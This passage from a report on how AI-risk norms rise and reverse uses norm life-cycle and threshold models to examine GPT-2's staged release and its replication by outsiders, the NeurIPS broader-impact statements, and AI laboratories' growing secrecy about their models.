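# How quickly norms about AI risk change, and what predicts their reversal

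## What a norm is and how its rise and reversal are measured

Norms about AI risk are shared expectations about how the companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, should behave to reduce the technology's harm. One norm is that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and another is that they don't disclose methods a criminal or a rival could copy. Since 2019 the field has adopted several such norms within months, then dropped or softened some of them and brought a few back.

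Training an AI model means using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the computation used in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In this field, the companies that train frontier models are called laboratories.

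Some norms about these models have lasted much longer than others. On 30 October 2023 a US presidential order required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. A new president revoked it on 20 January 2025, a little under 15 months later. Laboratories have not disclosed how they train their leading models for years, although no statute requires this secrecy.

Part of the explanation is that legislators can change explicit norms, such as laws and regulations, deliberately and quickly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from implicit norms, which people learn by watching what others do and what others punish. Legislators can't change implicit norms in the same way, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) also makes. Implicit norms can still change quickly, however.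 Smoking in public places became unacceptable in many countries quite fast, and Leibo and colleagues note that informal disapproval caused much of this change before comprehensive bans arrived. Silence about training also suits the laboratories commercially, which probably matters at least as much as the fact that the norm is unwritten.

### Norms, promises, laws and institutions

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a shared habit. If every laboratory happened to release its models on a Tuesday, nobody would criticize one that chose a Thursday. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people conform to a norm because they believe that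 others will conform and that others think they ought to. Companies may lose either belief. They may stop believing that their rivals comply, or they may still believe it but conclude that nobody would mind if they themselves stopped. In this report, a norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor ought to behave, whether or not a law backs it.

A promise binds only whoever makes it, whereas a norm is an expectation that other people share and that applies even to companies that never signed anything. A firm can break its pledge while the whole industry, including the firm, still believes it should have kept it, or keep a pledge that no competitor feels obliged to match. Voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no regulator can enforce as such, are therefore only evidence about norms, and that evidence is sometimes weak.

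In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom sort the statements that govern conduct into rules, norms and shared strategies. A norm specifies a kind of actor, an action, the conditions, and whether the actor must, may or must not do it. A rule, such as a law, adds an "or else", which is a threatened penalty for breaking it. A shared strategy has no "or else" and doesn't say whether the actor must, may or must not act. Repealing a reporting duty removes the "or else" but doesn't determine whether companies go on reporting.

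Sociologists use "institution" for a collection of practices and rules that hang together. Finnemore and Sikkink, who give slavery and sovereignty as examples, warn against treating such a collection as a single norm. Testing AI models before release is a smaller institution, made up of three expectations: the developer gives outsiders access, a government body or a contractor runs the tests, and the developer holds the release until the results are in. Any one of these expectations can lapse while the other two continue.

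Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in the justifications that people offer. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to influence, which is also useful when studying AI companies. If a laboratory skips a test and publishes a long defence of its decision, the norm it breached still exists, but if it skips the test without comment and nobody objects, the norm has probably gone.

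### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's development into three stages. During *emergence*, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that some conduct is wrong or required, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker whose campaign for wounded soldiers led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. During the *cascade*, once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow even without a domestic movement demanding it, because their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. By the last stage, *internalisation*, the conduct is so ordinary that nobody debates it.

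A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink report that this point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage reached it in 1930, with 20 states. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines reached it in May 1997, with about 60 states, and 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty by that December.

Among AI laboratories, emergence would involve a few researchers, or one company, arguing for a practice and trying it first. In a cascade, laboratories that never wanted the practice would adopt it because staff, customers and ministers keep asking why they haven't, while governments copy one another's agencies and laws. Internalisation would mean that engineers follow the practice without debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the professions a large part in this last stage, since training in medicine or law instils values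 as well as technique. AI engineers need no licence, and no professional body can bar them from practising, so one of the usual routes to internalisation is largely missing.

The scheme's numbers fit AI less well, because a third of the world's states was about 60 governments in 1997, while a third of the companies training frontier models might be two or three. Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that some adopters are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. The land-mine ban spread without the United States, and it could still do some good because mine producers such as France and Britain supported it. A norm against publishing a dangerous capability is more fragile, because one laboratory that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others.

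Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle has no stage for decline. They say that many norms never reach the tipping point and that established norms face competition from new ones, but they describe how norms rise in far more detail than how they decline.

### The threshold model, for joining and for leaving

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a mechanism for both the rise and the reversal of a norm. It considers choices between two options where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already chosen each one. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

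His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else will join after seeing only one rioter. The riot ends with one person, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

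The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*,

and the process stops where *F(r) = r*. Small changes in *F* can move that stopping point a long way. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number leapt to nearly 100.

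In Granovetter's basic model, nobody can leave after joining. But he lists walking out of a boring lecture among the decisions that thresholds govern, and he describes a "reverse bandwagon" in which a few people drop out and cause others to follow. The same arithmetic applies to leaving. Suppose 100 companies all keep some safety practice, and each has an exit threshold, the number of others that must quit before it does. If the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 up to 99, the first company quits, the second follows, and so on until the practice disappears. If the company with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only the first company quits and the other 99 keep the practice. Someone who saw only the first defection could not tell which outcome would follow.

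Who leaves can matter as much as how many leave. Suppose all 100 people in the original crowd have joined, and each stays only while he can see as many others as he needed in order to join. If the person with threshold 90 goes home, the nine people with higher thresholds follow him and 90 remain. If the person with threshold 0 goes home, the person with threshold 99 leaves next, then the person with threshold 98, and so on until the square is empty. In this model, the crowd loses the most people when the first person to join leaves.

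In real groups, a norm may survive on less support than it needed to spread, because the conditions for staying may be looser than the conditions for joining. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* refines the model and finds hysteresis, meaning that participation collapses at a different point from the one at which it took off.

This makes the timing of change hard to predict. A person's threshold stays hidden until it is reached, and people misjudge one another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The outcome also depends on who happens to be present. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. In 37%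 of the draws, the crowd contains no instigator, and in another 14% it contains one instigator but nobody who would join after seeing one person riot. About half of the crowds therefore never get past a single rioter.

Large groups may be more predictable than this suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes act before their threshold is met, or fail to act after it, and who can drop out again. In groups of 1,000, this noise let the cascade continue past gaps in the thresholds, and everyone joined within about ten steps. In groups of ten, results after 100 steps still varied with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without noise. The number of frontier laboratories is much closer to ten than to 1,000, so the small-group result may be more relevant to them.

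Experimenters can predict tipping when they know what people stand to gain and lose. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 participants into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. Players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the players' preferences switched to green one by one. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first to switch to green paid the most.

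In their model, the tipping threshold, as a share of the group, is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b/p*, where *b* is the benefit of the new behaviour and *p* is the maximum penalty for not matching others' behaviour. When the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30% and the model predicts that the group will switch. When the benefit is 14% of the penalty, the threshold is 43% and the model predicts no switch. The predictions held in 96% of the societies. Where players could set the penalty, they set it too high and kept a norm that had become bad for them.

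The experimenters chose *b* and *p* themselves, but an outsider forecasting an AI company's conduct can only guess what the company would gain by dropping a costly safety practice. That gain may also change each time a competitor releases something.

A fast change may also involve no cascade. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives handshakes, which became inappropriate almost at once when COVID-19 broke out, as an example of a norm change triggered by the environment. Everyone was reacting to the same virus. Similarly, several companies that sign the same document on the same afternoon may be responding to the same government and paying little attention to each other. A change is a cascade only if each adopter makes the next more likely to adopt, and the speed of adoption alone can't establish that.

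### How small a minority can overturn a norm

The best-known experimental evidence for tipping points comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had a planted minority, between 15% and 35% of the group depending on the trial, type a different name in every round.

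Minorities smaller than 25% of their group failed to win over the majority. The largest of them made up 21% of its group, and on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% or more succeeded every time. Those between 25% and 27% converted 72% to 100% of the other participants, and the one at 31% converted all of them. In one pair of trials, the failing minority and the successful one differed by a single person, much as in Granovetter's crowd.

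Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. Earlier theory and observation had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. In its summary of the literature, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as typical and adds that thresholds depend on network structure and on how people think and remember. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) models people who interact in groups instead of pairs. In this model, the critical mass can be very small when individuals are slow to change their views, and its effect depends on group size in a complicated way.

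With only a handful of firms, the percentage is almost meaningless. Among five laboratories, one is 20% and two are 40%, with nothing in between. The experimental setting also differs. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes stakes of ten cents a round and partners who could not identify each other. Laboratories know who their rivals are, and some have far more influence than others. The minority planted in the experiment never wavered, whereas a company may abandon its own commitment.

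The naming game differs from AI safety norms most in its payoffs. Players don't care which name wins, and everyone gains by matching. With a costly safety practice, a laboratory may do best when its rivals comply and it does not. A simulation in the supplement varies how much people like each option. When they like the new option twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can tip the whole population. When they like the old option twice as much, a minority can still tip the population, but it has to be larger than when people like both equally. By analogy, a few defectors could undo a norm that most firms find expensive more easily than a few enthusiasts could establish it. This is an inference from a simulation of naming conventions, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

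### Kinds of reversal and the dates that measure them

Reversal can mean any of three events. *Abandonment* means the expected conduct stops or a government repeals the rule. *Weakening* leaves the norm in place with a narrower scope, softer wording or more exceptions. *Renaming* changes the label or the stated purpose while much of the work continues.

A list of discontinued programmes would overcount failures if it included a government testing body that had only been renamed, with the same staff still testing the same companies' models. The opposite error can occur when a company weakens a policy by editing a few lines, which it can describe as an update. Observers who check only whether the document still exists will miss the change.

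Four dates describe the history of a norm:

- The *first proposal* is the earliest known public text that asks a given kind of actor to behave in the new way.
- *Adoption* is the point at which most of the actors a norm addresses say they accept it or act on it.
- The *first breach* is the earliest known occasion on which an actor that had accepted the norm went against it.
- The *reversal* date is the day on which the conduct stopped, or on which the repeal, the softer text or the new name took effect.

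The time from proposal to adoption measures how quickly a norm rises. The time from adoption to reversal measures its durability, meaning how long it keeps its content. A breach is dated separately because it may draw criticism that strengthens the norm, or it may be the first in a chain of exits.

The choice of starting point can change the measured speed of a norm's rise severalfold, as Finnemore and Sikkink's dates for women's suffrage show. The rise to the tipping point in 1930 took 82 years if counted from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, but 26 years if counted from the founding of the International Women's Suffrage Association in 1904. A count that starts in 1930 shows 48 countries adopting women's suffrage in two decades, about ten times the average yearly rate from 1848 to 1930. Each figure is correct, so a writer can make norm change look slow or sudden by choosing the start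 date.

Similar choices about dates arise with AI. The US reporting duty lasted 15 months from signature to repeal, but would have a shorter duration if counted from the first report a company filed. Adoption of a voluntary commitment looks very quick if dated from the signing, but the promised work may take another year to appear, or never appear. When a norm is stated on one date and acted on at another, the record should include both dates.

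When a norm is still in force, we know how long it has lasted so far but not how long it will last. If laboratories took up a practice in the summer of 2026 and still followed it in December, we know that it lasted at least a few months, which doesn't make it less durable than a norm that started earlier. Most comparisons also omit proposals that never caught on, because these leave little trace. Many of the people who organised for women's suffrage also ran a powerful campaign for temperance, but Finnemore and Sikkink note that it never reached a tipping point. A history that included only the suffrage campaign would overstate how often such efforts succeed.

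## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

Before 2019, AI researchers expected one another to promptly release the code behind a published paper, and often the trained model, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, broke with this norm on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months it published four versions, from smallest to largest, ending with the full model on 5 November. In a staged release like this one, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model before the full one and uses the interval to look for harm.

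### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story for several paragraphs and added a named biologist from a named university. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

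In that announcement OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It published the smallest version, a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who could do so at first, and to give the field time for discussion. It first described a sequence of releases, which it called staged release, in May.

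| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

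(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them.)

In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors of generated text still worked after further training changed the model's style.

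The Cornell team showed people news stories written with GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the stories from the model's samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure does not describe unaided output. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reports that the first survey, in July 2019, had 125 people in each group. At that size, each percentage could be off by seven or eight points.

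In later surveys, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small final increase as a reason for publishing. By the same reasoning, the August release of the 774-million model was riskier than the November release of the full model, because it raised the score by 0.65 points rather than 0.19.

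Detection went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. The gap matters because a site that receives a million genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at a 5% error rate, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that detectors would need help from human judgment and data about where a text came from.

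The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, which showed that extremists could do the same, though nobody had caught any doing so. By November, OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of misuse. This is fairly weak reassurance, because OpenAI couldn't see how people used the models they downloaded.

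### How outsiders reproduced the model

The delay could work only while nobody else published an equivalent model. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and follows the groups that tried to publish one.

The first came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In late May, after about two months' work, they announced Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news so that the team could study how to detect it. The team did not post the largest model publicly, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search for the person's name. It also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done.

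In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent around 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project. The final training run took about a week on hardware Google lent him for free. He later valued the computing at roughly $43,000.

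OpenAI staff talked with Leahy for an hour about how people might misuse the model, and he still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm. But he argued that somebody would eventually build something dangerous, and that developers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by then. This persuaded Leahy, who announced six days after his first post that he would not publish. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a collection of extracts and comments on the forum LessWrong, includes his reasons.

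Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* reports that on one standard test of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. Withholding the copy therefore kept little from anyone who wanted to misuse a model, although he had thought it was good when he first agreed to wait for objections.

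On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The project used about $500,000 of free computing from Google. Aaron Gokaslan considered most of that wasted, because the students trained ten models and the first was the best. He told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

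Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built their model by adapting Grover's training code. The Grover team had followed OpenAI in withholding its model, but it had released the code the students needed.

Google had commercial reasons to help. It rents out its own AI chips, which compete with NVIDIA's, and for a time its chips were the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2. Papers about such models advertised the chips. According to Gokaslan, Google was glad to support the project but asked the students to release the model quietly, because it didn't want headlines about giving away dangerous computing power.

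In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, such as that of an online conspiracy theory forum. The Grover team released its largest model the same month. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious user's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. In November OpenAI said it was completing its original release plan to give future developers a test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also influenced the decision.

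### The arguments over withholding

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative academic reaction in the first days, with some researchers accusing OpenAI of courting the press. The accusation came easily because researchers in the field constantly argue about credit. Calling GPT-2 too dangerous to publish also implied that it was a breakthrough, yet it used mostly familiar methods on a larger scale.

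By the end of 2019 there was decent evidence that OpenAI's concern was real. Its staff had discussed withholding models since 2018, when several of them contributed to a report on malicious uses of AI. OpenAI gave outsiders the full model to study and published findings that made the danger look smaller. But its employees also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. They had read a Google post in January 2019 that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and they wanted to shape the debate before Google released something. So they were seeking attention, but mainly for the question of what to publish. The attention also had a drawback, since Leahy said the mystique around GPT-2 was one reason he wanted to copy it.

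A more practical objection was that withholding the model hurt defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* made this argument, calling the restriction unnecessary for safety and bad for research. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought that researchers needed the strongest models to build detectors. Cohen made a similar point to MIT Technology Review in August. OpenAI's own results partly support them, since detectors became more accurate when trained on text from larger models. But OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May, so outsiders could work on detection without the weights, though they couldn't examine the model's internals or retrain it. I therefore expect that the harm to research was real but modest, and fell mostly on people outside the four partner institutions.

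Critics also said the delay was futile because others would soon catch up. One professor told reporters that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. That was about right for the work involved, but it took six months for a full-sized replication to be published. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-sized model.

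The defenders mostly conceded that GPT-2 might be harmless. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, argued that researchers would eventually build something that could be seriously misused and should decide beforehand how to handle it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the critic in the same magazine, defended studying a model's impact before release as the only sustainable way to do AI research. Kreps and McCain, in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, approved of the delay because it allowed time for monitoring and safeguards.

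The argument from practice never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous, so the lack of known misuse in 2019 doesn't count against it. This also makes the argument hard to refute, since a developer could use it to justify withholding almost anything. The useful test is whether other developers adopted staged release.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, later conceded that the decision to release GPT-2 in stages was mistimed. In an essay discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared the decision to a trader's bet that correctly predicts what will happen but not when. By 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

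### Who followed, and why

Five teams, counting Grover's, initially withheld their largest models, while two, at Brown and Salesforce, published theirs straight away. Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, said in May 2019 that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. NVIDIA published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights, and researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

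Their motives had less to do with caution than this count suggests. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to release the full model soon anyway. AI21 thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news and waited out of respect for colleagues. Zellers held back Grover partly to avoid annoying other researchers. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to the senior OpenAI employee. These motives drive the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. They can spread a practice quickly, but they give little reason to keep it once someone else has abandoned it and survived the criticism.

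OpenAI also borrowed an idea from computer security, calling the February decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. GPT-2 had no equivalent of the repair, and detectors, which came closest, weren't accurate enough. Salesforce drew the opposite lesson from the same field, arguing that defenders need access to the tools attackers might use.

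Even so, Salesforce discussed the ethics of its release at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for companies and researchers. The Brown students explained why publishing would help defenders. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these justifications show that the developers recognized an expectation few people would have held in early 2019, that developers should at least consider misuse before publishing a large language model.

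The expectation that others would wait for OpenAI was much weaker. Neither Brown nor Salesforce had accepted it, so by the previous section's definition, the first breach came from the Grover team in September. The team explained that similar models were already public, so the remaining restriction achieved little. The same fact contributed to OpenAI's decision in November. This is a small example of Granovetter's reverse bandwagon, in which the participants confirmed that earlier exits influenced them.

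Shevlane argues that companies can enforce such restraint better than universities, because managers review papers and can block publication. In January 2020 Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot model, and the next month Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model. Salesforce is a counterexample, so corporate control allowed restraint but did not ensure it. Google and Microsoft also did not release a series of increasingly capable versions, which was how OpenAI had returned to openness.

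### GPT-3 and a vaguer meaning

OpenAI also left them out with its next model, GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. In June it opened access through an application programming interface, or API. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation, while OpenAI kept the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Two students with a sponsor could no longer reproduce the model in a summer, though Leahy helped found EleutherAI that year, a group that set out to build open equivalents.

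The API gave OpenAI control that staged release could not. Once OpenAI had published a model's weights, it could not see how people used them or take them back. With an API, it could approve applicants, watch for misuse and cut off customers. OpenAI, which had created a for-profit arm in March 2019, gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the model: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily.

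OpenAI earned nothing directly from withholding GPT-2 and lost goodwill among researchers, but withholding GPT-3 let it build a business on selling access through an API. The safety argument for the API was sound, but after June 2020 outsiders could no longer tell from OpenAI's conduct how much that argument influenced the company, because restricting access now served both safety and revenue.

In 2019, "staged release" meant that anyone could download a weak version of a model first and a stronger one later. For a model that stays on a company's servers, the phrase has come to mean almost any limited launch, such as a trial with selected customers or a release without the option of further training. The first users may get the full model, and the company need not say what would make it widen access or stop. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 is staged only in this later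 sense. Under the definitions used here, developers abandoned most of the original practice but kept its name, which is the reverse of renaming. Searching company policies for the phrase would therefore not reveal the change.

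## 2020 to 2026: What AI laboratories publish and withhold

After GPT-2, the organisers of a leading AI conference required authors to write about the harm their work might do, but softened the rule after a year. Companies also began leaving technical details out of the papers that described their models, and most still do. The companies' practice has lasted longer, but it also protects them from competitors, so its survival is weak evidence that they worry about misuse.

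### The NeurIPS impact statement

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is among the largest in machine learning. In 2020 its organisers required every author to include a statement of the work's broader impact on society, good and bad. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues had proposed something similar in 2018, so the idea took about two years to become a rule.

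The organisers gave little guidance, and some of it conflicted. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one page told authors that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers said reviewers could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

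For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements to identify opt-outs. They found opt-outs in about 10% of all papers, 25% of theory papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

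Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a medical use without using an obviously positive word. Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted 300 randomly chosen statements by theme. Efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30%, and authors often presented it as a technical gain without saying what it would do for society. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19% and jobs in 6%. Another 6% discussed effects on the media, including the fake news that had worried OpenAI in 2019. Some authors listed only benefits, and a few declared that their work could do no harm.

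In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. They described the task as a burden, although 16% had asked someone outside their team for help.

For 2021, a new group of organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, but authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

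This weakened the norm. The organisers still expected authors to consider harm, but authors could now discuss it anywhere in the paper, which made it harder to repeat the 2020 studies and check whether the norm was still being followed. The new question was stricter in one respect, because authors could no longer answer it by describing benefits.

Ashurst and colleagues blame the poor statements mainly on incentives. Authors had to write a statement, but nobody set a standard for it or rewarded good ones. The researchers also think that one year with so little guidance was too short a trial to show what the requirement could achieve, which seems right. Even a perfect statement would not have limited publication, because NeurIPS asked authors to describe the risks of papers it was about to publish.

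The Partnership on AI, the forum that Salesforce consulted before releasing CTRL, went a little further on 6 May 2021, when it issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It had consulted people across the field and looked at biosecurity and cybersecurity, where, it notes, researchers routinely handle information that could cause harm. It wanted researchers to discuss the consequences of their work openly, managers to review those consequences early and praise staff who spotted problems, and conferences to review risky papers separately.

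The Partnership on AI's recommendations had no deadline, and no organisation had to report whether it followed them, so neither their adoption nor any reversal can be dated. The Partnership could only persuade organisations to follow them, whereas a conference can refuse a paper that lacks a required section.

### Companies publish less

In its April 2018 charter, well before GPT-2, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Its technical papers changed little at first. When it described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the amount of computation used, but withheld the weights.

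OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, than it had about earlier models. It published a long technical report with the model's scores on dozens of exams and an appendix on its risks, but left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, how it assembled the data, and the training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

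Other companies were already doing the same or soon did. On the day GPT-4 launched, Anthropic launched its first Claude model without giving its size. In May 2023 Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, having given the size of the first PaLM a year earlier. The timing fits a cascade, in which OpenAI's decision made Google's easier. But it also fits Google acting for its own reasons, since it had just lost its lead in public attention to ChatGPT and would have had good reason to stop helping OpenAI anyway.

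Google later tightened its rules on research papers too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

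The researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All these details come from one newspaper's interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). They are plausible, but nobody outside the company can count the papers it delayed.

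Google's research priorities seem to have changed as well. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators won a Nobel Prize. By July 2026, Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

### Measuring what companies disclose

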